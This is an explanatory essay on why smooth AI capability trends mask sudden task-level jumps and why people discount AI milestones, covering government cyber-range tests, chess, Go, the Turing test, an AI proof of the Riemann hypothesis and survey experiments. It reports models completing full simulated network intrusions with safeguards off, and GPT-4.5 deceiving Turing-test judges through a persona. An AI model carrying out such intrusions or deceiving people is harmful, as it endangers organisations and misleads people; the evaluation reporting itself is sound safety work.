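A steady line on a capability chart can combine many abrupt changes on individual tasks. METR reported that GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks close to its horizon (those that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours) on every attempt and failed another third on every attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 never succeeded on one machine-learning task that its successor, Opus 4.6, always completed. The average rises smoothly because these changes happen at different times for different tasks.

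The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has recorded such switches in hacking, a more dangerous ability. It tests models on cyber ranges, or simulated computer networks. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. The attacker has to steal data from a protected database, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in.

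| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Later version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The first complete attack on The Last Ones came in April 2026. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 had completed an average of 16 steps and that Mythos Preview completed 22. A chart of average steps would have shown a solid improvement, while a chart of complete attacks would have risen from none to some. Both charts would have been accurate, but the change in the second has obvious consequences because an attacker who stops at step 22 does not get the data.

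Steady improvement can produce such a step. Suppose an attack has 32 stages, the AI gets one try at each, and a single failure ends the attempt. If the AI fails at 20% of stages, it completes the attack less than once in 1,000 attempts. If its failure rate then halves with each new model, its chance of completing the attack rises to 3%, then 19%, 44% and 67%. Real models can retry a failed stage, so these numbers are only illustrative. Still, someone who counted complete attacks would see almost nothing for years and then a rapid rise, even though the failure rate had been halving all along.

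The change on Zero Energy was sharper. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that one model failed in every attempt and that both newer models succeeded in every completed run. The result surprised even the people who design these tests, who know the trend as well as anyone. AISI had spent five months building the range. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that it had expected the range to hold for "a lot longer".

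Some of the suddenness may come from the testing. AISI published no results from models between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so its results could have missed a period of partial success. On The Last Ones, models kept completing more steps as AISI let them generate more text, up to its limit of 100 million tokens (short pieces of text), so a model that never succeeded might do so if allowed to generate more. On Zero Energy, AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so the results do not show what the public versions could do to a real company.

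A chart that shows only success or failure also hides any improvement after models reach a 100% success rate. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded every time, but the median run fell from 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168.

Readers of METR's chart could have anticipated at least the first of these steps. Under METR's formula, a model with a 16-hour horizon has a slightly less than 50% chance of completing a 20-hour task, and Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. But the chart does not show which abilities correspond to 20-hour tasks, so readers who expected the number might still be startled to learn that an AI system can now take over a company's network without help.

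### Whether expectation could still explain fading alarm

Most forecasters, including the public, expected less progress than occurred, so if their alarm has faded, it cannot be only because they saw the progress coming. Repetition is another possible cause, because the students in the phone experiment stopped heeding warnings without having to predict anything. The AI effect is also possible, since it can lower people's opinion of an achievement even when it surprised them.

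The respondents in Epoch AI's analysis are closer to a proper test, since they expected most of the benchmark results. Three-quarters of them put the chance that highly advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. People can therefore have accurate expectations about AI and still be seriously concerned about it, as the Rescorla–Wagner rule allows. But worried people are more likely to read AI newsletters and fill in AI surveys, and these respondents gave their views before the results came in. Their answers cannot show whether a year of correct predictions made them calmer.

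A defender of the expectation theory can reply that a wrong forecast is poor evidence of surprise. Most people have never thought about FrontierMath, so a wrong guess about it on a questionnaire need not mean that the true result would surprise them. They may just expect AI to keep improving. Suppose someone gives a 95% chance that the best score will rise next year and a 2% chance that it will pass 90%. If the score reaches 94%, the news that AI has improved again carries 0.07 bits of surprise, and the news that the score has passed 90% carries 5.6 bits. A reader who takes in only "AI gets better at maths" is hardly surprised, although their numerical forecast was badly wrong.

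This reply is plausible for people who see a chart briefly and ignore its axes. It also implies that a faster trend would alarm them no more than a slower one, and that only a halt or a reversal would get their attention. Researchers could test this by asking people who had made forecasts how surprised they were by the results. If their surprise depended on the size of their error, they would be paying attention to pace. If nearly everyone said "not very", including those whose forecasts were far too low, a general expectation of progress would be a better explanation.

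People who bet money on AI progress do respond to its pace. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the price on one prediction market implied a better than 50% chance that someone would resolve P versus NP, another famous mathematics problem, before 2028, up from 5% a week earlier. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction. These bettors had already seen AI solve hundreds of open problems that autumn and surely expected it to solve more, but one result that came years early was still enough to change their forecast. Unlike most people who see a capability chart, they had a financial reason to care about dates.

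## How AI milestones were judged before and after they were reached

After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, bettors expected the next great theorem to be proved years sooner than they had before, but some commentators concluded that the proof was worth little because nobody could understand it. Critics had discounted a computer's victory at chess for similar reasons. If people lower their opinion of every ability once a machine has it, a capability chart can rise for years without making AI seem more formidable.

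The best evidence of such a habit is a pair of statements by the same person, judging a milestone before and after a machine reaches it. One such pair is a striking example of the AI effect. In other pairs, people thought more highly of the machine after its success, or repeated an objection they had held for years.

### Where the idea came from

Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler made the best-known remark about the AI effect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reported it in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". In his CV, Tesler gives the original wording as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

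Hofstadter's version is about which research is called AI. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, gives the example of programs that do algebra and calculus. Early AI researchers were so successful with them that the subject moved out of AI and into the study of algorithms. That can happen without anyone changing their mind about how much intelligence calculus takes. Tesler's own version is about intelligence itself. Tesler suggests that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they insist that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. Only this habit of redefining intelligence would make a capability chart less alarming.

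O'Toole, who traces the origins of quotations, found a related saying from 1971 and a cluster from the 1980s, such as "If it works, it isn't AI". In *Machines Who Think* (1979), the historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that each new ability brings "a chorus of critics" who say that it isn't thinking. She called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that once people understand a piece of AI, they call it just computation.

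Alan Turing made Brooks's point half a century earlier. In a 1948 report, quoted by Gonçalves (2025) in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, he wrote that people have little temptation to see intelligence in behaviour they can explain and predict. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent because one of them had worked out its rules.

Most of these remarks came from AI researchers complaining about how others saw their field. They seldom named the critics or gave dates, so the remarks show that researchers felt undervalued but not how many people changed their standards.

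### Chess

Some people discounted chess as a test of machine intelligence long before a machine could play it well. According to Gonçalves, Turing was happy to use chess as a first test until Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi objected in 1949. They found chess unimpressive because it follows fixed rules, and they wanted to see a machine master human language.

Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes Hofstadter's 1979 prediction that no program that could only play chess would beat everyone at it. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might answer an invitation to play with "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

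In February 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who recovered to win the match. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* reports Douglas Hofstadter's reaction: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Hofstadter had once ranked chess with musical composition and literature as a creative pursuit, but he now thought that only music and literature required a soul.

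This is the clearest case of the AI effect among the well-known milestones, but it has two complications. Hofstadter had changed his mind about chess more than a year before Deep Blue won a match against Kasparov, because of a decade of progress in computer chess. The change also followed from his earlier belief that only a general intelligence could play at that level. When Deep Blue came close, even though it couldn't say what checkmate was, as Davis noted, Hofstadter had to either call it generally intelligent or give up that belief.

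Others who had made predictions reacted differently.

| Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas Hofstadter | 1979: only a program with general intelligence could beat everyone | 1996: chess does not require thought |
| Herbert Simon | 1957: a computer will be world champion within ten years | 1996: Deep Blue thinks, though it relies on brute force more than expected |
| Drew McDermott | 1996: computers will need many years to challenge the best players | 1997: Deep Blue is "a little bit" intelligent |

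Simon, who studied human thought, had expected a champion program to choose its moves selectively, as a grandmaster does. Deep Blue relied far more on raw calculation, but Simon still called what it did thinking. The philosopher John Searle dismissed Deep Blue by comparing it to a pocket calculator. He had not changed his standard, since he had long argued that machines cannot think.

An improved Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the AI researcher McDermott (1997) admitted telling students a year earlier that such a win was many years away. McDermott thought the machine too narrow to count as really intelligent, since it couldn't pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. But McDermott rejected the more popular argument that Deep Blue only searched "blindly", arguing that each neuron in a brain is blind too and that any successful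 explanation of intelligence must build it from parts that are not intelligent.

Hofstadter and McDermott both compared Deep Blue to a flying machine but drew opposite conclusions. Hofstadter said a computer can play chess without deep thinking, just as a machine can fly without flapping wings. McDermott said that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess was like denying that an aeroplane flies. They agreed about how Deep Blue worked but disagreed about whether "thinking" refers to a result or to the process that produces it.

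Dismissing the machine sometimes served to reassure people. After the 1996 match, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo said that people who fear machines need not worry yet. In Time's *How Hard Is Chess*, an essayist wrote that Deep Blue had no more of a mind than a flowerpot, but conceded that machines could now do many things people had thought required a mind.

People were not always reassured. In *Man Still Most Interesting Computer*, Johnson found the 1997 result "easy to explain away" but, on reflection, thought it was eerie. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov called the computer's pawn sacrifice in the first game of the 1996 match a "wonderful and extremely human move".

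The Kasparov match also made headlines around the world, while other defeats by machines attracted far less attention. Van Gelder (1997) observed in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* that people lost to arcade games and pocket chess computers thousands of times a day and no longer noticed. They seemed to have got used to losing. A named champion and a definite result can apparently make people notice an ability that they ignore in daily life.

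### Go

In 1996 Saffo asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be after chess, and suggested the board game Go. Go has far more possible positions than chess, so a program cannot win by Deep Blue's methods alone. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned partly by playing against itself, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol by four games to one.

Lee had expected to beat AlphaGo easily. The 37th move of the second game astonished professional players and changed Lee's mind about the program. Lee had thought it merely calculated probabilities, but now called it creative. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites Lee's comment in a discussion of whether more intelligent systems are also more creative.

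Lee's opinion therefore moved in the opposite direction from what the AI effect implies, and Kasparov's respect for Deep Blue is a similar case. Turing's 1948 remark would predict both reactions, since each man knew his game well enough to appreciate a brilliant move but knew too little about the program to explain how it found the move.

Some researchers now discount both Go and chess. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that neither Deep Blue nor AlphaGo can solve problems outside its own game. McDermott had made the same reasonable objection about Deep Blue 19 years before AlphaGo won. Saffo had also called the next measure arbitrary when suggesting Go, so someone who agreed in 1996 had no need to lower their opinion of the game in 2016.

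### The Turing test

Turing's critics had asked for machines that could use language, and in 1950 he proposed a test of that ability. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He was predicting public opinion, and the AI effect would make that prediction wrong.

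The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a series of such tests. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) found that judges took the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of conversations, compared with 66% for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reported 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people. Judges in both studies spoke to one partner at a time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) used Turing's stricter arrangement, in which the judge compares a human and a machine directly. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a humanlike persona.

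Jones and Bergen did not change their standard after this success. Their 2023 paper already mentions the test's known limitations as a measure of intelligence. Judges in that study based their decisions mainly on language style (35%) and social and emotional traits (27%). The 2025 paper accordingly describes the test as an exacting measure of a model's ability to deceive people.

Other objections are much older. In 1995 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged the sponsor of an annual Turing-test contest to revoke the prize, and Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford gave a talk called "The Turing Test Considered Harmful". *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the usual reasoning. The test measures whether people think a machine behaves like a human, but some human behaviour is unintelligent, and some intelligent behaviour, such as fast and accurate arithmetic, is not humanlike.

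Gonçalves thinks these critics attack the wrong test. The contests of the 1990s attracted scripted chatbots in the style of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist with simple rules. Turing wanted a machine that learned, and he considered it cheating to arrange its education so that it automatically reached a planned result. Modern language models do learn from experience, which for them is an enormous amount of text. Gonçalves asks who would have claimed, before these models succeeded, that learning and using language takes no intelligence.

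Nobody can ask Jefferson or Polanyi this question, because both died decades ago. GPT-4.5 doesn't fit neatly on either side of Turing's distinction. It learned language without anyone scripting its replies, but an instruction to play a part helped it win 73% of the time.

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* says that this result "barely made the news". The AI effect could explain the limited coverage, but so could the fact that AI reached the milestone gradually. GPT-4 had come close in 2023, and by 2025 many people talked to chatbots every day. A formal pass added little to what they already knew, so they may have found it unsurprising without thinking any less of the ability.

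### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many there are up to any limit *n*. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by roughly the square root of *n* at most, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below one trillion, and under the hypothesis the estimate would be off by little more than a million at most.

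On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. It is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes how the organisations responsible for Lean confirmed the proof the next day. Several checking programs verified that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it without a loophole. The proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis, the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

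Nobody has understood the whole argument. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and the true figure was 60,000. McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard in *After the heroes*: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

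In 2024 the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland had already said, in a remark Häggström cites, that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems. The same year, the AI critic Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. Most forecasters also expected to wait much longer for such a proof.

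In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, calls the proof the result that people most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He argues that the methods behind it should work for anything that can be definitively tested, including the improvement of AI itself. He compares the proof to a company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%. The uranium is not yet fit for weapons, but the same process could soon make it so.

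The claim that people named this problem most often is hard to confirm. Häggström found Sutherland's remark and remembered a second example, a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander. When he reread it, he found that Alexander had written about P versus NP instead. It is easy to misremember after the event which warning signs people chose.

Yates compares the proof to AlphaGo's 37th move, and expects people to look back on it as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. Even so, Yates says the theorem will change few people's lives directly.

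De Toffoli and Duede make the harshest dismissal in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that mathematicians value proofs because people can grasp, share and check them without having to trust anyone. In the past, a mathematician usually had to understand why a theorem was true to prove it. An AI system can now supply the certainty without the understanding, which they consider the most important part.

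Less than a week after the announcement, a fellow researcher told Häggström that AI has no genuine creativity, because no AI has ever come up with a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) responds that people have never moved the goalposts so frantically. The new standard is also almost impossible to meet at present, because a mathematical question takes years to become famous and AI models have done independent research in mathematics for less than a year.

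### When it is reasonable to think less of a milestone

People use milestones as proxies for intelligence because they cannot measure it directly, just as schools use exams as proxies for knowledge of a subject. If a pupil passes by memorising a stolen answer key, the examiner learns that the exam was a poor test and can set a better one without unfairly changing the standard. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI benchmarks, since a correct answer does not reveal how the system arrived at it.

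Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, develops this into the strongest defence of changing one's mind about a milestone. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using a general ability that would also help with many other things. Skill at chess is therefore good evidence of intelligence in a human. A machine can acquire the same skill because its designers gave it the relevant knowledge or almost unlimited practice. Chollet says that designers can "buy" skill this way without giving the machine any general ability to learn. A machine's success at a single task therefore proves little about its intelligence, unless the task is to learn a wide range of unfamiliar tasks.

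On this view, much of what people call the AI effect is observers correcting an error. They had judged AI systems by a rule that works for humans. *AI Evaluation* (2014) likewise attributes the effect to AI systems often solving tasks without full intelligence. De Toffoli and Duede similarly argue that a proof was a reliable sign of understanding for as long as only humans produced proofs.

The size of a reasonable correction can be surprisingly large. Suppose someone in 1979 thinks that a program able to beat the world champion would have general intelligence with 90% probability. A program then wins, but it can't explain what checkmate is. Suppose a general intelligence would fail to explain this 1% of the time, and a narrow chess program 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the program has general intelligence is now:

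(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.09

The estimate falls from 90% to 9% without any bias. If the program had explained checkmate correctly, the estimate should have risen to more than 99%. Weighted by how likely each answer was, the two estimates average 90%, the same as the starting estimate. A fair-minded person who knows beforehand that every possible success will leave them less impressed should therefore already have a lower opinion of the milestone.

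McDermott's argument about blind search also limits the reasons for discounting a machine's success. Narrowness is a good reason, but the mere fact that people can explain how the machine works is a poor one, because a complete explanation of a human brain would remove the mystery in the same way.

Chollet's defence is very strong for Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which could only play games. It is weaker for the Riemann proof, because Claude also writes software and holds conversations. Häggström also argues that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research. A critic can still object that success in mathematics depends on unusually clear rules and automatic checking. But in fairness, that critic should also accept that AI is formidable wherever those conditions hold, as they often do in computer hacking.

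Some people have applied the proxy argument to the theorem, suggesting that if AI solved it sooner than expected, it must have been easier than expected. Häggström quotes a reply by Nate Soares, who warns about the dangers of advanced AI. Soares accepts the point and adds that finding radically better AI algorithms might then also turn out to be easier than expected. By this reasoning, deciding that a milestone was easier than it seemed can make a person more worried about AI.

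### Whether the objection came before the success

One practical test is whether critics stated the new standard before the machine met the old one. If they did, they cannot have invented it to explain the success away.

*Summits and Goalposts* proposes a similar test, based on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, in which a revised standard for intelligence is respectable if it commits its supporters to a new prediction. Astronomers made a revision of this kind when they found that Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. They proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and another astronomer looked there and found Neptune. By contrast, earlier astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe kept adding circles to their model that accounted for old observations but failed to predict new ones.

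The essay's example is Chollet's own benchmark, ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. AI models scored about 5% when it appeared in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 model reached about 80% in late 2024. Chollet and colleagues released a harder version in 2025 and a third in March 2026, in which a system has to explore an unfamiliar environment and set its own goals. Two 2026 models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored below 1% on the third version. Each version defines the next success in advance. But designers can follow this rule and still keep releasing new benchmarks indefinitely, so it also matters whether they think more highly of AI each time a system passes one.

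The objections to the four milestones do not all do equally well on the question of timing.

| Milestone | Objection after the success | Earlier statement of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1997 | Chess does not require thought | Turing's critics dismissed chess in 1949, but Hofstadter held the opposite view in 1979 |
| Chess, 1997 | The program can do nothing else | Davis made this point after the 1996 match |
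| Go, 2016 | The program can do nothing else | McDermott said this of Deep Blue in 1997 |
| Turing test, 2025 | The test does not measure intelligence | Minsky, Hayes and Ford attacked the contests in 1995 |
| Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | Mathematics aims at understanding | Thurston wrote this in 1994 |
| Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | AI must pose an equally important question | Häggström mentions no earlier statement |

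The claim about understanding has the most distinguished history. William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, wrote in the 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that mathematicians' task is to advance human understanding of mathematics. He discussed the four-colour theorem, which two mathematicians had proved in 1976 with a huge computer calculation. He thought the controversy over that proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness, and that mathematicians also wanted to understand why the theorem was true.

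In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. They argued that AI companies harm mathematics by using its famous problems as benchmarks.

Both statements preceded the Riemann proof, Thurston's by 32 years and the medallists' by ten weeks. Mathematicians who say that the proof leaves the main work undone are therefore applying an existing standard. A sceptic could say that machines prompted the standard in both cases, because Thurston wrote after a computer had helped to prove the four-colour theorem, and the medallists wrote just after OpenAI had solved another famous problem, about the equations of fluid flow. But the standard was in print long before AI could do research in mathematics.

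A more serious objection is that mathematicians did not always act on this standard. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, and the fame usually went to whoever found the first proof. McBurnett quotes a lecture from the summer of 2026 in which the mathematician Terence Tao urged colleagues to emphasize being first less and "proof digestion", which includes explaining and simplifying results, more. Tao's advice would have been unnecessary if the profession had already rewarded understanding above all. Mathematicians held the standard before AI succeeded, but they may now be giving it more weight.

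De Toffoli and Duede go further than Thurston. They acknowledge that mathematicians widely regard formal proofs, in which every step is explicit, as the gold standard, but suggest that the flood of AI-generated proofs might lead mathematicians to "rethink what they really want from proofs". Their emphasis on understanding passes the test of timing. A new ideal of proof that excludes what AI produces would fail it, because critics would have adopted the ideal in response to AI's success. The ideal could still be a good one, since an argument that fails this test for excuses can be correct.

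None of this settles how alarming the proof should be. In their introduction, the article's editors conclude that mathematics is not under threat after all. But even if mathematics exists for the sake of human understanding, an AI system that can solve problems beyond human reach might be dangerous for other reasons, and it is not reassuring that nobody can follow its reasoning.

### Selected quotations and changing critics

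Famous quotations cannot establish how common the AI effect is. Writers illustrating the effect naturally choose people who changed their minds, and Hofstadter's remark about chess is more memorable than Simon's consistency. An estimate would require recording the standards of a representative group before a milestone and questioning the same people afterwards.

The public conversation can also shift without anyone changing their mind. Suppose ten critics each have a different, fixed test for real intelligence. When a machine masters chess, one critic is satisfied and nine still object. When it masters Go, eight object. A journalist who interviews only the objectors will hear after every milestone that the true test is something else, and may conclude that critics keep changing their standards. Surveying all ten critics would show that the number of objectors falls with each success.

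Something like this may have happened with the real milestones. Jefferson and Polanyi wanted language in 1949, Hofstadter pointed to music and literature in 1996, and Häggström's colleague asked for great mathematical questions in 2026. These standards came from different people, so nobody in the sequence contradicted themselves. McCorduck, who had described the chorus of critics in 1979, later thought that the intellectuals who denied that machines think had grown too old to argue the point with conviction. If she was right, some critics stopped arguing without ever changing their standard.

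People can also be calm about a milestone without discounting it. Aaronson, a computer scientist, told his nine-year-old son about the Riemann proof, and the boy replied that he was not even surprised at this point. That sounds like a shifting baseline, in which a child who has grown up with AI breakthroughs may accept that the latest one took great intelligence and still regard it as normal.

Hofstadter's case shows that someone who discounts a milestone can still become alarmed later. In 1996 he also said that it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer produced music or literature at an artistic level. In a June 2023 interview, excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said that supposedly unreachable goals had begun "toppling": Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov, then Go, translation, answers to difficult questions, and even poetry. He now found the speed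 of progress terrifying and thought about it practically every day.

One person who had once thought the chess victory showed only that chess was easier than it looked later put it first on a list of warnings. One case cannot establish a general rule, but it suggests that someone might dismiss each point on a capability chart as it appears and still be frightened by the overall trend.

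## Experiments that tell people about AI advances

Experiments are more useful than Hofstadter's remarks about chess for learning how most people react when a machine masters something new. Researchers can randomly assign people to read about either an AI advance or something else, then compare their answers. In the best-known of these experiments, reading about an advance did not make people think less of the abilities they share with machines. In others, news of AI progress made people more worried, made them less worried or had little effect, depending partly on what the researchers told them AI would do.

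No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to see a capability chart and then measured their alarm. The nearest evidence comes from news articles, written forecasts and one public talk.

### Which traits people consider essentially human

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in the subject when AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they noticed people becoming defensive about such milestones and turning the conversation to what AI couldn't yet do. Santoro and Monin predicted that news of AI progress would make people place more value on the traits that machines lack and less on the traits that machines share with humans.

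A 2023 paper reported five studies with 5,111 participants in total. The research began with a list of 20 human attributes. Ten were abilities that AI also has to some degree, such as using logic and language and recognising faces. The other ten, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love, seemed distinctively human. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public saw a small gap between humans and AI on the shared attributes and a large one on the distinctive ones.

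In the main test, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or an article about trees, then rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits higher, but they did not rate the shared traits lower. Later studies tested whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and whether a shorter message would work. Just mentioning that AI was advancing was enough to raise the ratings of distinctive traits.

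Santoro and Monin call this rise "the AI Effect", but it differs from the effect that Tesler described. The strong form of Tesler's effect predicts that people will think less of logic once machines can use it. If a reader rates logic and humour at 5 points each, for example, news about AI should lower logic to 4. Santoro and Monin instead found the equivalent of humour rising while logic stays at 5, so logic falls only relative to humour.

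A small sample does not easily explain why the experiments found no drop. With about 400 people in each group, a study has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. One study could have missed a smaller drop, but in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Santoro and Monin report no drop for their experiments as a whole.

The result still does not directly test Tesler's claim, because participants rated how essential a trait is to being human, not how much intelligence it takes. People could consider eating essential to being human without thinking it takes intelligence. The 200 people in the first survey also rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 traits, even doing computations. If the later participants agreed, they had not yet accepted that machines had matched humans, which is when the AI effect should begin.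 Some devaluation may also have happened long before the study. In the SPSP article, Santoro and Monin suggest that pocket calculators had already made mental algebra irrelevant as a sign of true intelligence.

Comparison with machines does not always make people stress what is special about humans. *AI-induced dehumanization* found that when machines showed social and emotional skills, people credited them with a humanlike mind and then judged real people, particularly employees, to be less human. The effect weakened when the machines had abilities that no human has. Santoro and Monin's participants read about AI before ChatGPT made it part of daily life, so people who now talk to chatbots every day may react differently. Santoro and Monin ask whether people will get used to AI advances, but their experiments could not answer this because they did not track how the same people responded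 to repeated news.

### Bringing the date closer

Some people may ignore AI because they think its dangers are decades away. If so, a forecast of imminent change should alarm them more than a forecast of distant change. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this idea on 2,440 US adults in March 2024.

In an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The forecast date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group received no date. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs and rated their worry about losing work. They also said whether they supported policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income (a regular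 payment to everyone).

According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the three groups given forecasts were, taken together, more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group. But earlier dates did not generally raise concern more than later ones, and none of the forecasts changed support for the policies. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss on its own. People who read about AI's rapid development also expected automation slightly sooner.

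The date seems to have made little difference. The result does not show that 2060 frightened people more than 2026, because one group can pass the test for statistical significance and another narrowly miss it when their answers hardly differ. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between any two groups. It would almost certainly have detected a difference of 0.40, the size of the frozen-lake graph's effect.

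### Habituation, disbelief or fixed opinions

Habituation might explain the weak response, since ChatGPT had been in the news for 16 months by March 2024. But each participant read only one forecast, and Menon and Zhang acknowledge that their survey cannot track how a person's views change over time. Habituation also doesn't obviously explain why the 2060 forecast produced the clearest rise in worry, unless people had grown used to hearing about early dates in particular.

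Disbelief explains that result better. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the 2060 forecast more credible than the 2026 one, although they did not test this and list that among the study's limits. Suppose a reader would feel 8 units of worry if certain that AI would replace workers in 2026, and 4 units if certain that it would do so in 2060. If the reader gives the first forecast a 25% chance and the second a 50% chance, both produce 2 units, because the reader's greater doubt about 2026 offsets the greater worry it would cause.

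Other survey evidence complicates the explanation. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), the median respondent expected artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad human-level abilities, in two years. Many people may therefore have found a forecast of 2026 believable and learned nothing new from it. But a forecast of 2060 should have reassured the same people. They may have reacted to the list of threatened jobs and paid little attention to the date.

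Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn", which suggests that opinions were already fixed. Opinions moved more in an experiment in the United States and Germany, reported in *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024). Most people saw digital technology as a major threat to overall employment, and scientific information about its likely effects reduced their concern rather than raising it. The size of the reduction depended on their prior beliefs. Party loyalty had not settled people's opinions either. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) describe AI as not yet a strongly polarising political issue in advanced democracies.

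In Menon and Zhang's experiment, concern rose but policy views did not change. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) found the opposite in *Rage Against the Machine?* when they had some of 1,041 working-age people in Britain use generative AI. Those who used it felt no more at risk and liked the technology better, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy.

### When news of progress makes AI seem dangerous

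Few experiments on AI advances ask people directly about danger. Myers and Everett did so in several pilot studies with adults in Britain, reported in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026).

In one experiment, 331 people read either that experts expected AI to become far more intelligent than any human, or that AI could not match human intelligence in the foreseeable future. In another, 374 people read about an invented system called OmegaAI. Some read that independent experts had found it could identify a promising vaccine in minutes, and others read that the experts had found it no better than existing AI. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

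| What people read | Intelligence | Trustworthiness | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will not match humans | 4.21 | 3.26 | 4.05 |
| AI will surpass humans | 6.13 | 3.80 | 5.08 |
| OmegaAI is no better than existing AI | 3.60 | 3.10 | 4.39 |
| OmegaAI makes a vaccine breakthrough | 5.42 | 4.63 | 4.07 |

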